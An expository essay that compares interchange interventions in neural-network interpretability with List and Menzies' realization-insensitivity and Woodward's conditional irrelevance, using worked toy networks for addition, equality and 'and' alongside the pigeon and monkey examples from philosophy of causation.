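# Interchange interventions as tests of realization-insensitivity in neural networks

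## What is an interchange intervention, and what is a realizer?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input while setting part of its internal activity to the values that part would have on another input, then observes the output. Researchers use these interventions to test claims about how a network does its task, for example that it adds two numbers before adding a third, or that it first works out whether two shapes match. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by studying its inner workings.

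Philosophers of causation similarly ask whether a cause described in broad terms, such as a pain or an intention, has its effect however its physical details turn out. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, call a causal relation realization-insensitive when, roughly, the effect does not depend on those details. The philosopher James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance is closely related. Whether a swap inside a network directly tests for this in a real system depends on the details of the experiment and of the philosophical condition.

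### Networks as causal models

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation on that input. Training sets the weights, which don't change afterward, so in a simple network the activations then depend only on the input.

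That makes the network a causal model, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a function for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. Every unit is a variable. An intervention overrides one of the functions with a constant. The variable then keeps that value regardless of its usual causes, and everything downstream of it adjusts. Nobody can do this to a brain at will, but an experimenter can read any activation in a network and set it exactly.

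A causal model can also be very small. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that takes three digits and outputs their sum. A person might do this by adding the first two digits and then adding the third. As a causal model, this procedure has a variable S for the first sum and an output equal to S plus the third digit. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. If we intervene to set S to 9, the output becomes 12, because the third digit is still 3.

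S is a high-level variable, part of a simple model proposed as a description of the network. No single unit in the network needs to correspond to it.

### One swap, step by step

To test whether the network adds the first two digits first, the experimenter has to guess where S would be. This place, called the site, can be a group of units, a position in a layer, or a subspace, meaning some of the directions in the space of activations. Work on language models often uses subspaces. For example, in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a high-level variable may correspond to a set of orthogonal directions in one of the model's internal vectors.

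1. Run the network on the source input, here (4, 5, 6). Left alone, it outputs 15.
2. Record the activation at the site during that run.
3. Run the network on the base input, here (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the site with the recorded activation. Let everything after the site compute as usual.
4. Read the output.

The small model predicts the result of this intervention. S comes from the source, so it is 4 + 5 = 9, and the third digit comes from the base, so it is 3. The output should therefore be 12. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains, the experimenter knows the high-level answer in advance but has to run the network to learn the network's answer.

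If the network outputs 12, that is evidence that the site carries the first sum. An output of 6 would mean the swap changed nothing, which suggests the guess about the site was wrong. An output of 15 would suggest the site carries the total of all three digits. Any output other than 12 is a counterexample to the proposed description, at least with S at that site, and researchers usually try many sites before giving up on a description.

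One match is weak evidence, because the description is exactly right about S only if the intervention gives the predicted output for every pair of base and source. There are 1,000 three-digit inputs, and so a million such pairs.

Overwriting the site can change the output only if something downstream depends on the activation there. Researchers also look for S without a swap, by training a second model, called a probe, to predict the high-level value from the recorded activation. But a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which this happens.

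### Classes and realizers

The sum of two digits has 19 possible values, while the site might hold hundreds of continuously varying numbers. The alignment map specifies which activations correspond to which sum. It is a function from activations at the site to values of the high-level variable.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds the map from inputs. For each input, the map takes the activation that the network produces at the site and assigns it the value that the high-level variable has on the same input. An activation that no input produces therefore gets no value. If two inputs produce the same activation at the site but different values of the high-level variable, the map is not well defined, and the high-level model is not a correct description of the network under that alignment.

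The activations that the map sends to one high-level value form a class, and each is a realizer of that value. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes a network small enough that its realizers can be listed. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its task is to tell whether the first two inputs stand in the same relation (same or different) as the last two. The high-level variable is whether the first two inputs are the same. The site consists of two units. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both turn negative results into zero.

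| First two inputs | Activation at the site | High-level value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | same |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | same |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | different |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | different |

"Same" has one realizer and "different" has two. In this network it cannot matter which of the two is present, because both units feed the next layer through identical weights. The next layer therefore depends only on the units' sum, which is 1 for both realizers of "different". The pair (1, 1) never occurs at the site, so the recipe above gives it no label.

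But people chose those weights by hand. Training gives no such guarantee, and in a large network nearly every input may produce a slightly different activation at the site. Even in the imagined adding network, the activation at the site may differ between (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 7), although the third digit doesn't affect S.

### The pigeon and the crimson target

Philosophers call it multiple realization when one higher-level state has many lower-level forms. Pain is the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all plausibly feel pain although their nervous systems differ, so pain is unlikely to be identical to any one kind of brain state. Philosophers drew an analogy with computing, where the same program can run on different hardware. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive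 Science's *Multiple Realizability* points out that no single physical process occurs in every machine that executes "copy".

Those cases compare different bodies or machines, whereas a trained network is one machine with fixed weights, and only its input varies. Terence Horgan described a closer case in 1993, when he suggested that a mental state might have many realizers even within one person, given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. List and Menzies give a laboratory example of roughly this kind. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program could predict from the neurons' average firing rates, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average, so one intention has many possible realizers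 in the same brain. We can therefore ask whether the intention or the particular firing pattern caused the reach.

Stephen Yablo (1992) illustrates the question with a pigeon that has learned to peck at all red targets and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was red, or because it was crimson?

The target's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but any other red would have worked too. Citing crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. Yablo concludes that redness is the better candidate because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it has neither too much nor too little detail. Woodward's blog post *Proportionality* (2021) makes the same argument with a pigeon named Sophie and a scarlet target. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, restates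 the example with two variables. One has the values red and not-red, and the other lists individual shades such as taupe, scarlet, cyan and crimson. Every change in the first variable changes whether the pigeon pecks, while many changes in the second do not.

In network terms, red is the high-level value, the shades of red are its class, and crimson is the realizer that happens to be present. *Causal Abstraction* also uses the pigeon to explain why one would merge many low-level values into one.

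Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* describes another pigeon, trained to peck at crimson patches of any shape. Suppose it pecks at nothing else. Crimson and scarlet are both red, but this pigeon responds to them differently. Classifying both shades as red doesn't reveal how the two pigeons differ, because the difference is in how they respond to the shades. Similarly, an alignment map specifies which activations count as the same high-level value, but not whether differences among those activations affect the rest of the network and its output.

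### Same-value and different-value swaps

If we replace the original pigeon's crimson target with a scarlet one, the bird should still peck, but if we replace it with a cyan one, the bird should stop.

Interchange interventions divide in the same way. In a same-value swap, the high-level variable has the same value for the base and the source. In the adding network, for example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (3, 0, 6). The first two digits sum to 3 in both, so the site receives another realizer of the value it already had (or, by chance, the identical activation), and the output should stay at 6. In a different-value swap, the variable has different values for the base and the source, as with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the output should change to the high-level model's prediction.

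The test needs both same-value and different-value swaps. If the output did not depend on the site at all, every same-value swap would still leave it unchanged, as predicted, so only a different-value swap can show that the site affects the output.

Both kinds of swap are common even on small tasks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues work through a version of the equality task with four shapes as input, each of three types. One of their different-value swaps has the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). In the base, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct answer is False. In the source, the first pair does not match. When the swap puts that value into the base, neither pair matches, so the two relations are the same and the answer changes to True. The task has 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 pairings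 of a base with a source. In 3,645 of these, a little over half, the two inputs agree on whether the first pair matches, which makes them same-value swaps for that variable. This count includes 81 trivial swaps that pair an input with itself.

These operations have other common names, which writers use inconsistently. "Activation patching" usually means an interchange intervention, and Geiger and colleagues propose to treat the terms as synonyms, but some researchers also apply it to ablations, which overwrite a site with zeros, an average or noise. Geiger and colleagues, in the paper on computational explanation, list "resampling ablation" as another name for interchange interventions in general. *Causal Abstraction* attributes a narrower use of that term to Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who apply it to same-value swaps, in which the base and source agree on a high-level variable.

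## What do List and Menzies, and Woodward, require of a high-level cause?

An alignment map sorts activations into classes but doesn't establish whether differences within a class affect the output. Philosophers of mind face the same question about neurons, and two of their answers are precise enough to compare with an experiment. List and Menzies published one in 2009, and Woodward published the other in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) after several earlier attempts.

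List and Menzies were answering an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. The monkey's neurons encode its intention to reach for a target (I1), and it then makes the reach (A1). On this occasion a particular pattern of firing, N11, realizes the intention, though other patterns (N12, N13 and so on) could have done so. N11 is sufficient for the reach. The intention also supervenes on the neurons, meaning that it can't differ unless something about the neurons differs. According to Kim's exclusion principle, when one property is sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. On this principle, N11 caused the reach and the intention did not. By the same reasoning, the activation at the site in a neural network would cause the output, and a high-level variable such as the sum of two digits never would.

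### Making a difference

List and Menzies reply that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without it either. The pill made no difference. On their account, the presence of F causes the presence of G only if two counterfactuals are true:

- Presence: if F were present, G would be present.
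- Absence: if F were absent, G would be absent.

They illustrate this with a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures patients at 150 mg or more. When a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, the cause is a dose of at least 150 mg, because only that description makes both counterfactuals true. "Above 50 mg" is too broad. It includes 100 mg, which cures nobody, so the presence counterfactual is false. "Exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because without that dose the patient might have taken 200 mg and still recovered, which makes the absence counterfactual false. Proportionality is therefore a requirement for being a cause.

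The monkey's intention, I1, also passes both tests, because the monkey reaches for the target if it has I1 and not otherwise. N11 passes the presence test, but whether it passes the absence test depends on what the monkey would have had instead. If the monkey would have had N12, it would still have had the intention and still have reached, so N11 fails.

### Nested spheres

List and Menzies settle such questions by adapting David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals. In this theory, nested spheres of possible worlds surround the actual world, and smaller spheres contain worlds more similar to ours. The closest P-worlds are the worlds where P is true in the smallest sphere that contains any such world. The counterfactual "if P were true, Q would be true" is true if Q holds in all the closest P-worlds.

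Lewis put only the actual world in the innermost sphere. List and Menzies allow other worlds there too, and their account needs this change. If F and G are both actually present, Lewis's rule makes the actual world the closest F-world. G is present there, so the presence counterfactual is automatically true and can't rule anything out. In the drug example, "a dose above 50 mg" would pass, since the patient did take more than 50 mg and did recover. To exclude that answer, the innermost sphere must also contain a world in which the patient takes 100 mg.

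They also give reasons that don't depend on their own account. Lewis himself granted that some differences between worlds don't matter when we judge similarity. Worlds that differ from ours only in those respects should then be as close to ours as ours is to itself.

List and Menzies also object to an inference that Lewis's rule allows. "If I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" doesn't imply "if I stirred sugar and castor oil into my tea, it would taste sweet", but Lewis's rule makes this kind of inference valid whenever the antecedents are true. They think it is just as bad in that case, and they point out that we often don't yet know whether the antecedents are true when we use counterfactuals to predict or decide.

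List and Menzies also include in the innermost sphere the worlds that differ from ours in admissible background conditions. They follow Woodward in holding that admissibility depends on context and discipline. Economists, for instance, sometimes require a fundamental causal relation to hold whatever information people have, and geneticists usually require one to hold across environments. This leaves much to judgment, which can affect how a causal relation is classified.

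### When both levels are causes

With this account of causation, List and Menzies restate the exclusion principle: a property and another that supervenes on it never both cause the same effect. Let M be a mental property, N the neural property that actually realizes it, and B a piece of behavior. Their compatibility result is that M and N both cause B exactly when

1. B is present in all the closest M-worlds,
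2. B is absent in all the closest not-M worlds, and
3. B is absent in all the closest not-N worlds that are M-worlds.

Conditions 1 and 2 amount to the claim that M causes B. The proof shows what else must hold for N to cause B as well.

N's presence counterfactual follows from M's. N and M are both present in the actual world, so the closest N-worlds and the closest M-worlds all lie in the innermost sphere. Every N-world is an M-world, so if B is present in all the M-worlds in that sphere, it is present in all the N-worlds there.

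N's absence counterfactual is true only if B is absent from all the closest worlds without N. Some of these worlds may also lack M. Those worlds are among the closest worlds without M, so B is absent from them, given that M causes B. In the others, M is present through another realizer, and B must be absent from these too, as condition 3 requires.

List and Menzies call the relation between M and B realization-sensitive if B is absent in all the closest not-N worlds that are M-worlds, and realization-insensitive if B is present in some of them. Each definition is the negation of the other, so every causal relation falls under exactly one.

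The exclusion principle, restated in this way, is true of some systems and false of others. If a small change in the realizer would have stopped the monkey's reach, the intention and N11 can both be causes of it. Whether the principle holds depends on how the particular nervous system works, so analyzing the concept of causation alone can't settle it.

### How much "some" allows

The formal definition of realization-insensitivity is weaker than the informal idea that the realizer doesn't matter, because it requires only that one nearby alternative realizer preserve the effect.

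Suppose that I1 has four possible realizers, the patterns N11, N12, N13 and N14, and that N11 is the actual one. The monkey reaches with N11 or N12, but the reach fails with N13 or N14. The monkey never reaches without the intention, and worlds without the intention are farther away than worlds with any of the four patterns. The table shows how the definitions apply to four arrangements of the spheres.

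| Position of the realizers | Does I1 cause the reach? | Does N11 cause the reach? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four in the innermost sphere | No | No | No causal relation to classify |
| N11 and N12 innermost, the others farther out | Yes | No | Insensitive |
| N11 alone innermost, the others tied for next closest | Yes | No | Insensitive |
| N11 alone innermost, N13 next, N12 and N14 farther out | Yes | Yes | Sensitive |

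The nervous system is the same in every row, and only the judgments of similarity differ. In the third row, two of the three nearest alternatives stop the reach, but the relation is still realization-insensitive because the other, N12, preserves the reach.

The first row shows that the account can also be strict. If a realizer lies in the innermost sphere, the presence counterfactual for I1 requires the reach to occur with that realizer. When M is a cause and the innermost sphere contains all of its realizers, B must occur with every one of them. The word "some" allows exceptions only among realizers outside that sphere. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to decide first how far an alternative realizer may differ from the actual one and still count as an ordinary variation.

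The definition also has an odd consequence when M has only one realizer. In the small equality network, the activation (0, 0) is the only realizer of "same", so there are no worlds in which "same" occurs without it. It is trivially true that the effect is absent in all such worlds, so the relation counts as realization-sensitive, even though no change of realizer could remove the effect.

List and Menzies can accept part of this. They suggest that realization-sensitivity might be a plausible sign that a higher-level property is identical to its physical realizer. If "same" and (0, 0) always occur together, calling them both causes does little harm.

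The relation is also realization-sensitive when the intention has other possible realizers but they occur only in more remote worlds. Suppose the monkey has no intention to reach in any of the closest worlds without N11. Then the relation is realization-sensitive, however many other firing patterns would have produced the reach.

### Downward exclusion

The definitions imply that if M causes B and the relation is realization-insensitive, then N does not cause B. Some closest world without N still has B, so it is false that B would be absent if N were absent. List and Menzies call this downward exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. On this account, the intention caused the reach and the firing pattern did not, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

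Upward exclusion is also possible. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson targets, the target's being crimson, rather than its being red, causes the peck. A monkey that performed some very specific action only when it had N11 would be a similar case.

List and Menzies think downward exclusion is typical in the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, which study higher-level properties. They start from ordinary causal judgments, using two examples from Lewis. In one, someone fires a large bullet at another person at point-blank range. Plausible changes in the circumstances wouldn't save the victim, and we readily say that the shot caused the death.

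In the other case, Lewis writes a letter that gets one candidate a job. The losing candidate moves to a distant city instead, marries someone there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have existed, and so would never have died. Still, we hesitate to say the letter caused the death, because so many small changes would have broken the connection.

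List and Menzies extend this preference for robust connections from changes in background circumstances to changes of realizer. If we are reluctant to call something a higher-level cause unless its effect survives some change of realizer, the higher-level causes we accept will usually exclude their realizers as causes. They describe this reluctance as an empirical observation about speakers, but they support it with examples rather than data on what speakers say. Their claim that downward exclusion is common depends on this premise, but their logical result does not.

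The result depends on a counterfactual account of causation. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) calls it excellent news for advocates of top-down causation, if they like accounts of this type. Kim did not like them, because he thought of causation as the production of an effect, which he considered stronger than counterfactual dependence. On his view, a firing pattern might produce a reach even if another pattern would have done so in its place. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is.

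### Woodward's minimal condition

Woodward starts from interventions rather than similar worlds. Under his minimal condition for causation, (M*), X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changed the value of X would change the value of Y. An intervention here is a manipulation of X that can affect Y only through X.

(M*) is very permissive because one suitable pair of values is enough. Under (M*), both the redness and the scarlet color of a target cause the pigeon to peck, because replacing a scarlet target with a blue one stops the pecking. Woodward also considers a stricter condition, (M**), which requires a pair of values of X such that every intervention that changes X from one to the other changes Y in the same way. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails (M**), because some targets that aren't scarlet are red and the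 pigeon pecks at those. Woodward regards neither condition as more correct, and he generally works with (M*).

Woodward accepts that the scarlet color caused the peck, but he considers this claim inferior to the one about redness because it omits that the bird would also have pecked at crimson or maroon. A causal claim can go wrong by asserting a dependence that doesn't exist, which he calls falsity, or by failing to convey one that does, which he calls omission. Failures of proportionality are often omissions.

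Woodward has changed his definition of proportionality more than once. His 2010 condition (P) required the description of the cause to convey accurate information about when each state of the effect would occur, and nothing more, so that different states of the cause go with different states of the effect. Critics then produced a variable that meets (P) but omits most colors. They also produced respectable causal relations that fail (P) because two values of the cause have the same effect.

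The replacement, (P*), is a rule for comparing explanations of an effect specified in advance. Other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents what the effect depends on, without implying dependencies that don't exist. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock quotes a later wording, in which one choice of variable is more proportional than another to the extent that the resulting claims avoid falsity and omission.

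(P*) applies only to explanations that someone can actually produce. Woodward mentions that Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. An explanation that existed only in principle, in the equations of physics, didn't give him the understanding he wanted.

(P*) doesn't always favor the coarser description. Suppose we describe the pigeon's targets with a variable that has a separate value for every shade, and list which shades make the bird peck. This is less economical than "red", but it omits nothing. Under (P*) the two descriptions do equally well, so we may use the coarse variable but don't have to. Woodward introduces conditional irrelevance to explain why we lose nothing by using the coarse variable.

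### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward had described the underlying idea ten years earlier, in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), as a realization-independent dependency relationship. In such a relationship, interventions that change one upper-level variable reliably change another across a range of lower-level realizers. He used the monkey's intention as an example, and compared it with the pigeon and with a heated gas. We don't say that the exact arrangement of the gas's molecules raised the pressure, because any other arrangement with the same temperature would also have raised it.

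Conditional irrelevance is meant to capture this more generally and more precisely. Let X be a set of higher-level variables, Y a set of lower-level variables and E the effect. According to Woodward, Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if

- X is unconditionally relevant to E: for each variable in X, some intervention on it would change E;
- Y is also unconditionally relevant to E; and
- once interventions have fixed the values of X, no intervention on Y that is consistent with those values would change E.

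In the pigeon example, X is whether the target is red, Y is its exact shade and E is whether the bird pecks. Changing the target from red to not-red changes whether the bird pecks, and so does changing it from scarlet to cyan. Changing a red target from scarlet to maroon has no effect. The shade must also make no difference when the target isn't red, and changing it from cyan to periwinkle doesn't start the bird pecking. The shade is therefore irrelevant to the pecking, given whether the target is red.

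Woodward requires the lower-level variables to be relevant to the effect because, without that clause, a variable that never affected the pigeon would also count as conditionally irrelevant. A referee pointed out to him that the clause breaks the usual analogy with probability theory, where independence is a special case of conditional independence. He kept it because he was interested in lower-level variables that do matter, but make no further difference once the higher-level variables are fixed.

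A variable can be a cause under (M*) even if the way it is realized still affects the outcome once its value is fixed. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (Rellihan 2024) gives a simplified medical example. Suppose that LDL cholesterol blocks arteries, HDL cholesterol has no effect on them, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. Raising the total by raising LDL makes the blockage worse, so total cholesterol is a cause under (M*). But the split between LDL and HDL still matters when the total is fixed at 200, because 150 LDL and 50 HDL would block the arteries more than 100 of each.

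Rellihan infers that a higher-level variable must satisfy (M*) to be causally relevant at all, and must satisfy conditional irrelevance to be autonomous, meaning that we can leave out the lower-level details without losing any information about this effect.

Woodward stresses in a note that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, because it requires that no difference among the realizers affects the outcome. Finding many realizers in one class is therefore not evidence of conditional irrelevance.

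The requirement is strict enough to cause trouble for role functionalism, a popular view of the mind. Role functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, whatever physical state plays that role, so humans, octopuses and cyborgs could all feel it. Rellihan objects that their pain states aren't interchangeable. Replacing the state that realizes pain in a human with the corresponding state of a cyborg would likely cause a seizure or death, not an attempt to avoid the source of the pain. This objection depends on differences between bodies, whereas in a single trained network an experimenter can at least replace one realizer with another.

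### Exceptions

Woodward doesn't expect complete conditional irrelevance to be common, and he allows weaker forms. In one, a few rare lower-level states may make a difference as long as almost all the others don't. In another, the lower-level details may be irrelevant only within some large range of values, including the ones most likely to occur.

Woodward's main example is gases. Given the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, the positions and momenta of its molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behavior. The arrangements that do make a difference form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen arrangement has zero probability of being one of them.

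He also cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who discuss a simple computer model that reproduces realistic fluid flow while ignoring most of what the fluid's constituents do. They remark that if such details always mattered, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer.

Irrelevance is relative to an effect. Once we know a gas's thermodynamic variables, the quantum mechanics of its molecules is irrelevant to much of its behavior, but we still need it to explain the gas's specific heat, the energy required to warm it. Woodward also thinks it plausible that neurobiological details affect many psychological phenomena even when all the psychological variables are fixed. He accepts this, and says that in those cases an explanation that mixes the two levels will be better than a purely psychological one.

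Woodward argues that, where conditional irrelevance holds, a higher-level explanation of the effect is no worse than a lower-level one, even if we could produce both. This is a more modest claim than that of philosophers such as Brad Weslake, who have tried to show that higher-level explanations can be better than explanations from fundamental physics even for someone who could calculate everything. It matters for neural networks that Woodward's claim covers cases where the lower-level explanation is available, because anyone with the weights can carry out the full lower-level calculation.

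### Screening off, and where the two accounts part

Both accounts derive from Yablo's treatment of proportionality. In Matthew McGrath's 1998 terminology, a property F screens off a property H from an effect G if anything that had F without H would still have G. Being red screens off being crimson from pecking, since the bird would still peck at a red target that wasn't crimson. On Yablo's view, roughly, a cause is proportional if it screens off all its more specific versions and none of its more general versions screens it off. Being colored doesn't screen off being red, because the bird wouldn't peck at a colored target that wasn't red.

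List and Menzies share the aim but avoid Yablo's formulation because it treats mental states as related to neural states the way red is related to crimson. A crimson thing has to be red as a matter of logic or metaphysics, but many physicalists think that a brain state guarantees a mental state only in worlds sufficiently like ours. Woodward describes conditional irrelevance as a generalization of screening off to variables with any number of values.

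Of the two, conditional irrelevance is closer to the original. In the third row of the table, N12, N13 and N14 are equally close and only N12 preserves the reach. The intention doesn't screen off N11 in this case, because the monkey might have had the intention without N11 and failed to reach. Conditional irrelevance fails for the same reason, yet the relation is realization-insensitive.

The accounts also differ in which realizers they cover. List and Menzies consider only the worlds nearest to the actual one in which the actual realizer is absent. Woodward's full condition covers every realizer consistent with the high-level values, however remote, and every high-level value, including those that aren't actual. If a single remote firing pattern realized the intention but stopped the reach, complete conditional irrelevance would fail, but realization-insensitivity could still hold.

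The order of strictness reverses when each high-level value has exactly one realizer. We then can't vary the realizer while keeping the value fixed, so Woodward's last clause holds trivially, provided that both sets of variables are relevant to the effect. Under List and Menzies' definition, however, the same relation is realization-sensitive. Neither result is based on experiments with alternative realizers, because there are none.

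Woodward calls the two ideas very similar, but in his notes he disagrees with List and Menzies about claims that fail proportionality. They consider such claims false, so on their view the firing pattern did not cause the reach. Woodward thinks such a claim can be true but uninformative, and that a true higher-level claim doesn't exclude a lower-level one. Rellihan attributes Woodward's position largely to (M*), which is so permissive that a firing pattern or a shade of red easily qualifies as a cause.

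List and Menzies' distinction is all-or-nothing, while for Woodward, proportionality and conditional irrelevance can hold to different degrees. He gives no general rule for how many exceptions are too many. He says that whether to ignore a small or rare influence depends partly on how rare it is in nature and partly on whether including it is worth the extra complexity.

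## How does swapping activations test whether within-class differences matter?

Conditional irrelevance concerns what happens when a high-level value stays fixed and its realizer varies. An experimenter can create this situation directly in a network by swapping different activations from the same class into the site and reading the output each time. Some interchange interventions do this, while others test other aspects of the high-level model. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), combines the results of both kinds.

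### What a perfect score requires

Let f_b(h) be the network's output on base b when the activation at the site is set to h. Let h(s) be the activation that source s produces there, and V(s) the value of the high-level variable on s. Swapping h(s) into the run on b gives f_b(h(s)). The high-level model predicts g(b, V(s)), which depends on the source only through V(s). In the adding example, g is the source's first sum plus the base's third digit.

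Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA as the share of all ordered pairs of inputs for which the two results agree. They first convert the network's raw numbers into an answer, for example by taking the most probable label, and "output" here means that answer. If IIA is 1 over every pair, then

f_b(h(s)) = g(b, V(s)) for every base b and every source s.

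This equation contains three requirements:

- Constancy: two activations in one class give the same output in every base.
- Difference: in some base, a change from one class to another changes the output.
- Mechanism: the outputs are the ones that the high-level model predicts.

Mechanism implies constancy, because if V(s) = V(s′), then f_b(h(s)) = g(b, V(s)) = g(b, V(s′)) = f_b(h(s′)). It also implies difference, as long as the variable affects the output in the high-level model. But a network can satisfy constancy without mechanism, and only constancy is about differences among realizers.

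### Constancy as conditional irrelevance

Woodward's definition applies to a network if X is the high-level variable V, Y is the activation at the site and E is the output. Fixing V restricts the site to one class, and varying Y means replacing one activation in that class with another. If these replacements never change the output, the activation is irrelevant to the output, given V. Constancy is therefore the last clause of conditional irrelevance, limited to the activations the experimenter tests.

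The base supplies what Woodward calls the background circumstances, meaning everything relevant that the site doesn't control, such as the third digit. Constancy has to hold in every base, so it also requires a kind of stability, by which Woodward means that a relationship persists when the background changes.

A same-value swap is the special case in which one of the two activations is the base's own. Running the network normally gives f_b(h(b)), the swap gives f_b(h(s)), and constancy requires the two to be equal. Such a swap can test only the base's own class, which for the base (1, 2, 3) is the class of realizers of the sum 3. To test whether realizers of 9 are interchangeable on that base, the experimenter needs two sources, such as (4, 5, 6) and (9, 0, 1), and compares the two outputs.

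A network can pass every same-value swap and still fail this second comparison. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes a tiny network for "and", which should output true only if both inputs are true. The network has two hidden units, H1 and H2, and outputs true if their sum is above 1.8.

| Input | H1 | H2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
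| true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| true, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

If we hypothesize that H1 carries the first input, "true" has two realizers in H1, 0.60 and 0.94. Swapping them on the base (true, true) leaves the output true, since 0.94 + 1.28 is 2.22, and swapping them on (true, false) leaves it false. The two realizers of "false" are also interchangeable on their own bases.

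But on the base (false, true), H2 is 0.94. Putting 0.94 into H1 gives a sum of 1.88 and the output true, while putting in 0.60 gives 1.54 and the output false. Both activations are supposed to mean that the first input is true, yet the network's output depends on which one is present. (The network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives a site that works, which is the paper's motivation for learning alignment maps.)

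### A site that does nothing

Constancy is easiest to satisfy at a site that has no effect. Suppose we give the adding network a spare unit that always holds the first sum, but set all its outgoing weights to zero. For any given base, f_b(h) is then the same for every h, so every same-value swap passes, as does every comparison of two sources with equal values.

Woodward's relevance clauses exclude this case because no intervention on the spare unit changes the output. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward (2020) calls the relation conditional causal independence and keeps the relevance requirement.

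In the swap test, the difference condition requires that some change of class changes the output. If there are at least two classes, this excludes inert sites and no others, where a site is inert if all the tested activations give the same output as each other in every base. Suppose that two activations give different outputs in some base. If they belong to different classes, the condition holds. If they belong to the same class, any activation from another class must give a different output from at least one of them, so the condition still holds.

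The same argument shows that Woodward's two relevance clauses hold or fail together here, because the experimenter changes the high-level value by changing the activation. His minimal condition for causation, (M*), requires only one intervention that changes the effect. Satisfying the difference condition is therefore weak evidence for any particular high-level model.

### When only the prediction is wrong

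Suppose another version of the adding network computes the first sum twice, once at the site and once elsewhere. It then adds half of each result to the third digit. On ordinary inputs the two results are equal, so the answer is correct.

If we swap the activation from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output is 9 (half of 9, plus half of 3, plus 3). The high-level model predicts 12, so the swap fails. But every source whose first two digits sum to 9, such as (9, 0, 1), gives the same output. Constancy and difference both hold, and only mechanism fails.

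The high-level model is wrong about this network because it omits the second route. But the output is the same whichever realizer of 9 is at the site, so the error is not due to realization-sensitivity. A failed swap can therefore show that the high-level model misdescribes what the variable does without showing that it matters which realizer is present.

One network can have both problems. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give another network for "and". Its first hidden unit, H1, is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, with true as 1 and false as 0. H2 is 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The output is true if H1 + H2 is above 1. This network is correct on all four inputs, but its IIA is 81.25%, because 6 of its 32 swaps fail (16 ordered pairs at each unit). These are the three failures at H1:

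| Base | Source | H1 + H2 after the swap | Predicted | Output | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | true, false | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | true | false | Constancy |
| false, true | true, true | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | true | false | Mechanism only |
| false, true | true, false | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | true | false | Mechanism only |

In the first row, the base's own activation of 0.50 gives a sum of 1.05 and the output true. Replacing it with 0.45, the other realizer of "true", makes the output false. In the other two rows, both realizers give false, which doesn't match the prediction. The three failures at H2 follow the same pattern. So two of the six failures depend on which realizer is used, and the other four occur with either one.

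The first row is also plausibly a case of realization-sensitivity in List and Menzies' sense, because 0.45, the only tested alternative to 0.50, removes the effect. As before, this depends on similarity. If 0.45 were as close to the actual case as 0.50 is, the first input's being true at H1 would fail the presence test and wouldn't count as a cause.

Ordinary testing can't reveal this constancy failure because H1 is 0.45 only when the second input is false, and then the correct answer is false anyway. The swap combines an H1 of 0.45 with an H2 of 0.55, a pair that no input produces.

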